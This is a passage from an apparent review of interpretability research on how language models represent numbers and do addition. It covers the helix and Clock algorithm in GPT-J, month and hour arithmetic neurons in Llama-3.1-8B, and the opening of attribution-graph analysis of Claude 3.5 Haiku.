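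Training on addition can also produce remainders that probes can read, but whether it does depends on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three digits. The probes were near-perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, so the model has to learn modular addition. Single-token numbers don't require this, and with them the probes stayed near chance and the peaks varied with the training method and the random seed. Learning problems like "36+59=" would therefore not be enough to explain the periods in a pretrained model.

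Fu and colleagues warn against inferring modular structure from a spectrum alone, and cite the earlier GPT-2-XL study as an example of doing so. The filtering results don't rely on that inference, because they show that filtering changes the model's answers. Probes also recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, which had up to 671 billion parameters, so those models have readable remainders as well as spectral peaks.

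### A line, digits or circles

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) instead models number codes as a line along which position increases with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found such a line in GPT-J. Along the direction in which its vectors for 0 to 99 vary most, their position is close to a linear function of the number, although three-digit numbers seem to have a separate code.

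However, the line is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, so it accounts for 99.7% of the variation. When they added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, so the remaining 0.3% corresponds roughly to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.003 \times 833} \approx 1.6$ per number and about 2.2 for the sum of two. Any error above 0.5 gives the wrong answer. The line can therefore place 36 + 59 in the nineties, but the model needs something else to get the last digit.

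Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models encode a number by its decimal digits, with each digit on a circle. Such a code is hard to distinguish from one made of Fourier features. Any function that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can contain only the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. All four peaks in GPT-2-XL are at these periods, and a peak at 3.3 also appeared when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiplication. A model that assigned each last digit an arbitrary vector could produce the same peaks.

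The two descriptions differ more for the tens digit. A pure digit code gives all numbers from 90 to 99 the same tens component, while the position on a circle with period 100 moves by 3.6 degrees with each number. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such a circle to GPT-J's vectors for numbers that don't end in 3. The numbers that do end in 3 fell roughly where a smooth circle would place them, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is only modest evidence for the circle, because the fit selects the directions in which the numbers come closest to forming one. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the causal evidence for both the linear and the digit description limited, and tested their own by patching.

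### The helix

Their description combines the line with several circles. A point that moves around a circle while also moving steadily forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the residual stream at the token of a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$
$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

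$B(a)$ lists the values of the basic functions for the number $a$, and each column of $C$ is the direction in the residual stream that carries one of them. The full version uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and has nine functions. One of them, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" takes the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum of GPT-J's number vectors after the first layer. The peak at 2 is fragile, appearing in an analysis of 360 numbers but vanishing when one more is added. The paper also includes a period of 100, partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Independent support for these choices has to come from the interventions.

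To fit the helix, they first reduced the vectors to their 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then found $C$ by linear regression and converted the result back to the model's full dimension. To test the fit, they patched the vector that the formula gives for 36 into a corrupted run, where ordinary patching would use the real vector from a clean run, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose.

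For comparison, they inserted the first nine principal components of the real vector ("PCA" below), a fit that used the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in $a$. The table gives the rise at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
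| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $x$, given $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding baseline because no other nine directions capture more of the variation between the vectors. Since the helix does better with nine functions, it must capture more of the variation that matters for the sum. The circles alone restore 82%, nearly as much as the full helix.

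Several controls support the result. The helix still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix directions from the vector at $a$ hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

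The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation result is the most informative because solving $x - 36 = 0$ only requires the model to repeat 36. The helix still restores only 68% of the effect, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the formula leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may use additional structure and limit their main claim to addition.

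### 36 + 59 as angles

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds two numbers with a form of the Clock algorithm that earlier researchers had found in small networks. Each circle works like a dial, and the model adds the angles of the two operands:

| Period | Angle per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Matching answers from 0 to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | all odd numbers |
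| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | all multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5, 15, 25, …, 195 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

If the angles were exact, the dial with period 100 would make the other three unnecessary. But an error of more than 1.8 degrees on that dial gives the wrong number, while the dial with period 10 tolerates up to 18 degrees. Suppose the correct answer is 95, but the model's angle on the period-100 dial is 10 degrees too small and points to about 92. The dial with period 10 still points to numbers that end in 5, and the closest of these to 92 is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because they provide built-in protection against imprecise codes.

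The periodic features cannot distinguish 95 from 195, because the two numbers differ by 100, which is a multiple of all four periods. The linear part of the helix can distinguish them, since it only has to be accurate to within 50. Many of GPT-J's important neurons promote answers periodically, with a period of about 200, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think these neurons may also separate answers below 100 from those above.

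### From heads to MLPs in GPT-J

The proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, turn them into a helix for $a + b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads convert that helix into logits.

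For the second step, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched every head at the last token and found that 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them. They sorted these heads by what the heads write and where their influence goes. A head that only delivers operands should act through later components, and helices of $a$ and $b$ should describe its output well. They scored this as

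$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{DE}{TE}\right)\frac{\mathrm{helix}(a,b)}{\mathrm{helix}(a,b,a+b)}$$

$DE$ and $TE$ are the head's direct and total effects. The second fraction divides the effect of patching in a fit that uses only the helices of $a$ and $b$ by the effect of patching in a fit that also uses the helix of $a+b$. A corresponding score identifies heads that write the sum directly to the logits.

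| What the head carries | Heads | Main layers | Reads mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands | 11 | 9–14 | the tokens of $a$ and $b$ |
| Sum | 5 | 24–26 | the last token |
| Both | 4 | 15–18 | $a$, $b$ and the last token |

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced all 20 outputs with the helices that this sorting assigns to them, and the replacements kept almost 80% of the real outputs' effect.

The five heads that carry the sum don't appear to compute it. They come after the MLPs that build the sum, and path patching shows that they depend mainly on earlier MLPs. Heads of this kind would also explain why Zhou and colleagues found short periods in the attention layers of GPT-2-XL, since those layers may write out remainders that MLPs have computed. Only the four heads that carry both the operands and the sum could take part in the addition.

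For the third and fourth steps, patching 11 of the 28 MLPs (layers 14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix in $a+b$ fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their influence passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and the MLPs increasingly affect the logits directly. Using an unrelated method, the equal-answer experiment of Stolfo and colleagues placed GPT-J's change from operands to answer at about the same depth.

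Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the whole residual stream at the last token. At some layers, a helix in $a+b$ with nine functions restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. They found a similar fit in Pythia-6.9B and a weaker one in Llama 3.1-8B, and took these results as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

The fit does show that the model has combined the two numbers in a non-linear way. The linear part of the helix is no evidence for this, since the model could get it by adding the linear codes of 36 and 59. But $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/10)$ is not a weighted sum of functions of $a$ and functions of $b$, so adding the operands' helices can't produce it. The fit doesn't show which method the model used, however. A collection of heuristic neurons that promoted odd numbers, multiples of 5 and numbers in the nineties would also produce a combined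 output that depends on $a+b$ and contains the same periods.

### Waves in single neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked GPT-J's MLP neurons by attribution patching and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons. When they mean-ablated all the others, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. About three quarters of the neurons they kept are in the 11 important MLPs.

They then modelled each neuron's *preactivation*, the number it receives before the non-linear function is applied. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the formula is

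$$N_n^l(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)$$

where $t$ runs over $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and $T$ over 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each $c$ is a strength, and each $d$ gives the position of a wave's peak. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, fitted to 10,000 sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones and mean-ablated all other neurons, a kind of test that the bag of heuristics still lacks. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons' real values.

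The test is easier than it looks in one respect, because the formula contains terms in $a+b$. For a neuron in layer 22, the experimenter computes those terms from the true sum, so the neuron receives a function of 95 even if the earlier neurons haven't produced one. The 75% therefore measures how well waves describe each neuron's input. It doesn't show that the fitted neurons could add 36 and 59 by themselves. A stricter test would replace only the neurons in layers 14 to 18, fit them with only terms in $a$ and $b$, and let the rest of the network run normally.

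The fits again separate the two stages. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons' inputs depend mainly on $a$ and $b$ separately, and from layer 19 on they depend mainly on $a+b$. About 700 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of these neurons are after layer 18. Using the logit lens, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons whose input is periodic in $a+b$ often promote answers with the same period.

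### Errors of ten

A periodic code should also affect which wrong answers a model gives. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-J with four worked examples and found that 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The share was 73% for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, 87% for Google's PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest that the closed models use Fourier features too. This is weak evidence, because a model that handled each digit separately would also be off by a multiple of 10 whenever it got only the tens digit wrong.

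Kantamneni and Tegmark looked more closely at GPT-J's wrong numerical answers. Of these, 45.7% were too small by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too large by exactly 10. A statistical test found no significant sign that errors such as answering "85" to "36+59=" were more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as they should be if the model were forgetting to carry.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces GPT-J's off-by-10 errors to the way the model reads out the answer. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the correct answer is 95, 85 and 105 also get strong support. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which gives 85 an advantage over 105. This explains the pattern well, but it doesn't favour the Clock algorithm over a bag of heuristics, because neurons that promote every number ending in 5 would support 85 and 105 in the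 same way.

### The missing step

The central operation of the Clock algorithm is the step from the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the helix of $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities for it. For 36 and 59 and a period of 10, these give

$$\cos 216^\circ \cos 324^\circ - \sin 216^\circ \sin 324^\circ = -0.654 - 0.346 = -1$$
$$\sin 216^\circ \cos 324^\circ + \cos 216^\circ \sin 324^\circ = -0.476 + 0.476 = 0$$

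A cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 mean an angle of 180 degrees, which represents a last digit of 5. The calculation requires multiplying values from 36 by values from 59. A neuron in GPT-J adds up its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function rather than multiplying them, so the model would have to use many neurons together to approximate the products.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that they could not isolate this computation in the model. They note that networks can carry out the details of an algorithm in many ways, and that even one-layer networks trained on modular addition don't all use the same algorithm. They therefore think the Clock may be one of several methods.

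The gap matters for the dispute with Nikankin and colleagues, because their formula for neurons also fits a rule. Take a neuron whose input is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10}$$

The neuron's input is largest when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9. If the non-linear function passes on only large inputs, the neuron fires mostly for such pairs and their close neighbours, and its output direction could promote numbers that end in 5. One could describe this neuron as part of the Clock algorithm or as a heuristic about last digits. The GPT-J results show that many neurons take waves as input, but not whether the neurons together carry out a multiplication or work more like a table of digit pairs.

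The case is also weaker outside GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose GPT-J for the detailed analysis because its MLPs are simpler, and they did not study individual heads and neurons in the other two models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the helix works well at the operands but less well for the sum at the last token. They think this model probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because of its gated MLPs, and note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3-8B differ from those in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues have since reported periodic neurons in Llama 3.1-8B, so the model may still use periodic functions despite the weaker result for the sum.

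### Periodic codes that a model can ignore

A good fit at the last token can also be misleading. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count a row of identical items. They examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained probes at the last token to read the cosine and sine of the count for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

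At the last layer Dai and Fan examined, the probes could recover the period-10 values in all six models. But a wave is easy to predict from any representation that increases smoothly with the count, so they compared the probes with waves calculated from a linear estimate of the count. The probes did better in only two models.

They then rotated the two period-10 directions by the angle corresponding to one to nine additional items. If the model used this angle to produce its answer, the last digit should have changed accordingly. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the predicted digit. Rotating a randomly chosen pair of directions changed the answer just as often.

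The rotation test alone is inconclusive, because changing 95 into 98 would also require turning the dials with periods 2, 5 and 100, which still match 95 when only the period-10 dial is rotated. But Dai and Fan also mean-ablated the periodic directions that their probes could read, and none of the 20 answers they checked in each model changed. The same layer did contain the answer in another form. When they swapped only the part of the vector along the output directions of the answer tokens, five of the six models gave the other prompt's answer (or its first digit) in every informative trial.

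The result shows that a periodic code can be readable at the last token of a model that doesn't use it there. It doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-J needs the helix at its operands. The task is counting rather than addition, and none of the six models appears in the work on the helix. The result also concerns the end of the network, where a model may already have converted a periodic code into logits. For GPT-J, the direct test would be to change all the periodic components of the sum from 95 to 98 after layer 18, shift the linear part to match, and see whether the model answers "98".

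## Trained subspace interventions: one addition mechanism for numbers, months and hours

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in GPT-J that turns the codes of 36 and 59 into a code for 95. Feucht and colleagues looked for this step in Llama-3.1-8B by using subspace alignment to find where the model combines the two numbers, then examining the neurons there. They also compared plain sums with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

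### Days and months on circles

The model could also answer without any such sum, by arranging the months in a circle and moving six steps round from August, much as small networks do when they add modulo a fixed number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays and months in two pretrained models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that split an activation into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

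Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to map the vector at the weekday's token to a point on a circle, moved that point to another day's position, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They see the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

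But the intervention changes the day before the model has combined it with the number of days, so it shows that the model can identify the day from its position on the circle, not that the model adds by moving around the circle. Having the circles also isn't enough to do the task. GPT-2 has them and answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B.

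Llama-3.1-8B may not use the weekday circle as a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the model's layer 2 activations around the circle at constant speed. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. This fits a model that recognises seven separate days and could look up a number for each, although Gupta and colleagues did not study how the model adds.

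Llama-3.1-8B's errors also count against moving around a circle. A circle has no starting point, so "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Feucht and colleagues tested every starting point with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared questions whose sum stays within the first cycle with those that go past its end:

| Task | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past its end |
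|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

### Swapping one variable at a time

To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues trained a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream. Let $h_o$ be the last token's vector on the original prompt and $h_c$ its vector on another prompt. The intervention replaces $h_o$ with

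$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

The vector thus takes the other prompt's values along the $k$ directions only. If the original prompt asks for one month after July and the other for three months after January, the predictions are:

| Variable swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Starting month | February (one month after January) |
| Offset | October (three months after July) |
| Result | April (three months after January) |

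Feucht and colleagues trained a separate $R$ for each variable and task, after every attention layer and every MLP. They used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing, all of which the model answers correctly. They tried up to eight directions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition. The table gives the share of test swaps at layer 18 that produced the predicted answer. For plain addition, the starting point is $a$ and the offset is $b$.

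| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 points. Both inputs are therefore available separately just before this MLP and the result just after it, which is good evidence that the MLP does much of the combining.

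The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where more than a third of the operand swaps fail. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands are more "fused" at this point. The timing of the transfer could explain why. In the closely related Llama 3-8B, both operands reach the last token by layer 16, so the MLPs in layers 16 and 17 may already have started to combine them. In the weekday task, the name of the day seems to reach the last token only around layer 18, so earlier MLPs could do little to combine the operands there.

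Swaps between months prompts also can't determine the form in which the directions hold the result. A swapped result gives February whether the directions hold the month, the number 2 or the number 14.

### From 6+8 to February and back

Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped results between tasks. They combined the directions for the result of an addition with those for the result of a months question, and copied the values along all of them from "6+8=" into a months prompt. If the model adds numbers in both tasks, it should convert the copied 14 to a month and answer "February". Patching at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. The patch also didn't make the model answer "14", so the later layers treated the copied sum like one from a months question.

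In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give "14". It did in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The patch never raised the probability of a month.

The most telling result is that the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers when copied into an addition prompt, although both lead to March. Their position on a 12-step circle would be the same. Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of result months at the last token and could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. This is weaker evidence because they searched only the five directions of greatest variation and might have missed a smaller circle.

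Feucht and colleagues call the answers that are too large by 100 an "echo". Copying the sum from "six months after August" raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 becomes the more probable answer. Periodic codes could explain part of this, because 14 and 114 have the same angle on all the periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). An addition prompt needs some other information to distinguish the two. Months questions never need it, since their sums are at most 36, so the copied activations may not specify the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but only as a possibility.

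Weekdays are harder to explain. When Feucht and colleagues copied a weekday sum into an addition prompt, the answer was consistently too large by 4, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. But the results of a later experiment were most consistent with Saturday counting as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The weekday task seems to use the same mechanism as addition, but the evidence that the model converts a day to a definite number is much weaker than for months.

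The patch from months to addition also helps explain why the model gets many months questions wrong. On "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. When the model answered questions like this incorrectly, copying the result into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions, about as often as for months questions in general. Many of the errors must therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum to a month.

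### Turning all the circles at once

To find out what form the sum takes, Feucht and colleagues trained probes at the last token of plain addition problems. For every period $T$ up to 150, one probe predicts $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/T)$ and another predicts the sine. From about layer 15, the probes worked best for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but less distinct signal, and the team chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit base-10 numbers. When the team applied the same probes to the other tasks, the sums again lay on circles with these base-10 periods rather than the tasks' own periods, such as 12 for months.

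They then used the probes to change the model's answer. "What month is four months after March?" has the sum 7, and the aim was to make the model continue as if the sum were 6, which should give June instead of July. If $r_T$ is the distance of the original point from the centre of the circle with period $T$, the intervention moves the point to

$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

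where $n'$ is the new sum and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For this question, the angle changes from 180 to 0 degrees on the circle with period 2, from 144 to 72 degrees for period 5, and from 252 to 216 degrees for period 10. The circles with periods 20 and 50 turn as well. This is a more complete test than Dai and Fan's, which turned only the circle with period 10.

Averaged over prompts, steering moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. The probes were trained only on additions, so their effect on months and hours is good evidence that the tasks share these directions. The results for individual prompts were much less consistent. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

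The intervention enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the periodic features alone may not override what the later layers compute. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. Enlarging the code can show that the later layers respond to a direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much they rely on that direction at its normal size. The test also covered only additions with operands up to 10 and target sums up to 23, so it doesn't show whether turning the circles from 95 to 98 would change the answer to "36+59=".

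### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies within the directions that carry the result:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^{\top}d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that $d$ lies entirely within those directions. A random vector of length 4,096 would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$ for the 16 directions used in addition. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for addition, or 0.2% of the layer. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these except one neuron for hours were among the 28 for addition.

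They then tested the 28 neurons in three ways: setting their activations to zero, setting the activations of all other neurons in layer 18 to zero, and reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations. The figures for the calendar and clock tasks cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
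| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions. On a prompt about 24-hour time in the military, for example, accuracy fell from 86% to 48%.

These are large effects for so few neurons, but other layers must also be able to do part of the addition. The MLPs in every other layer stayed intact throughout, and without the 28 neurons, the model still gets about a quarter of the sums right, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance. By comparison, Nikankin and colleagues' circuits for Llama 3-8B have 200 neurons in each of 16 layers.

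The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, which is how much the sum must increase before their activations repeat. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, and the output directions of different groups are perpendicular, so the groups can work in parallel without interfering. The two strongest neurons with period 100 matter only for plain addition, the only task whose sums can exceed 100.

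Two neurons with period 2 show how short periods help the model separate the answer from its neighbours. Neuron 10297 responds when one input is even and the other odd, so the sum is odd. Neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Their output directions are almost identical where they carry the sum, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons on months questions, the model still roughly located the answer, but probability moved from the right month to the months on either side, which have the wrong parity.

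### How the neurons could multiply

The trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm require products such as $\cos wa \cos wb$, where $w = 2\pi/T$. A neuron in GPT-J can't form such a product directly, but a neuron in Llama has a gate that makes it easier. Its activation is

$$z = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the directions from which its two inputs read, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. If the first input follows $\cos wa$ and the second follows $\cos wb$, the neuron approximately computes their product where the first input is positive.

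Some of the 28 neurons seem to work in this way. In the hours task, the gate of neuron 8887 responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. Its other input responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six or eleven hours. Feucht and colleagues call this a *split* pattern and hypothesise that it helps the model combine information from the two inputs. They count 17 split neurons in the hours task, but fewer may actually multiply one operand by the other. Their formal criterion requires each of a neuron's two inputs to favour one operand clearly, but doesn't require the two inputs to favour different operands.

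The other neurons have a *mixed* pattern, in which both inputs respond to both operands. In plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed. This doesn't prevent them from multiplying. If both inputs followed $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and SiLU passed the value unchanged, the activation would be

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 = \cos^2 wa + 2\cos wa\cos wb + \cos^2 wb$$

The middle term is the product the identity requires. Other neurons would have to cancel the remaining terms, and Feucht and colleagues do not show that this happens.

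The neurons' outputs add together to give the answer, so no single neuron has to identify it. For example, four hours after 18:00 is hour 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each neuron with period 5 adds an arrow on the circle for that period, with a length set by its activation, and the sum of these arrows points roughly at 2. The sums for periods 2, 10 and 20 also point in the right directions.

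This fills much of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. We now know one layer in which Llama-3.1-8B combines the inputs, a small set of neurons on which this step depends, and the form in which they write the result. The exact computation is less certain. The evidence for the adding arrows comes from plotted examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced activations in GPT-J with fitted waves to see whether the model still gave the right answers, but Feucht and colleagues did not do this with their 28 activations. The account also fits the calendar and clock tasks better than "36+59=", because the operands of plain additions are hard to separate before the MLP.

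Some neurons with long periods are probably missing as well. When only the 28 neurons remained in layer 18, most of the additional errors occurred on sums of two large numbers. Circles with periods up to 20 have the same angles for 95 as for 75 and 115, so the model needs longer periods or some other code to distinguish them.

All these results come from Llama-3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues say we can't assume other models use the same mechanism. They also studied only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "four months before July".

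### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts a sum to a month, although many of the errors seem to arise in that step. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), bears on it indirectly. They extended the months questions to sums of up to 96, on which Llama-3.1-8B was right only 36.3% of the time, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on questions with sums up to 24. One version learned from the correct answers and reached 71.9% on the full set. Another was trained only to move the codes of the two inputs at layer 18 closer to perfect circles, without ever receiving a correct answer, and reached 73.3%.

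A further test complicates this seemingly strong support for the circles. Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on the circles from the fine-tuned models into the original one and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had an equally small effect. When they instead copied the 16 directions along which the fine-tuned and original models differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed something outside the circles that the model needs to answer correctly.

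Cleaner input codes help only a little, as we would expect if the main difficulty lies in converting the sum into the answer. If the model often reaches the sum 30 for "twenty months after October" but then fails to turn it into June, cleaner codes for October and 20 can't help much. Todd and colleagues did not determine whether the 16 directions improve that conversion or an earlier part of the calculation.

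## Attribution graphs: addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Feucht and colleagues hypothesized which variables Llama-3.1-8B uses and then searched for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that needs no such hypothesis. It breaks a model's MLPs into millions of candidate parts and traces which of them led to a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and uses "36+59=" as a test case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the same sum further. Both papers study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024 whose weights Anthropic has not published.

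### Replacing the MLPs

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, which they call *features*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,a^{l'}$$

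Here $x^l$ is the residual stream, $a^l$ holds the features' activations, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU returns its input if that input exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The training loss penalises both approximation error and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

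The imitation is far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time on a set of fairly difficult prompts.

To correct the imitation for the prompt being studied, they add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

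With these quantities fixed, features influence one another linearly. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. The influences on a feature add up to the value that its threshold then tests. An *attribution graph* shows the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers as nodes, with these influences as arrows between them.

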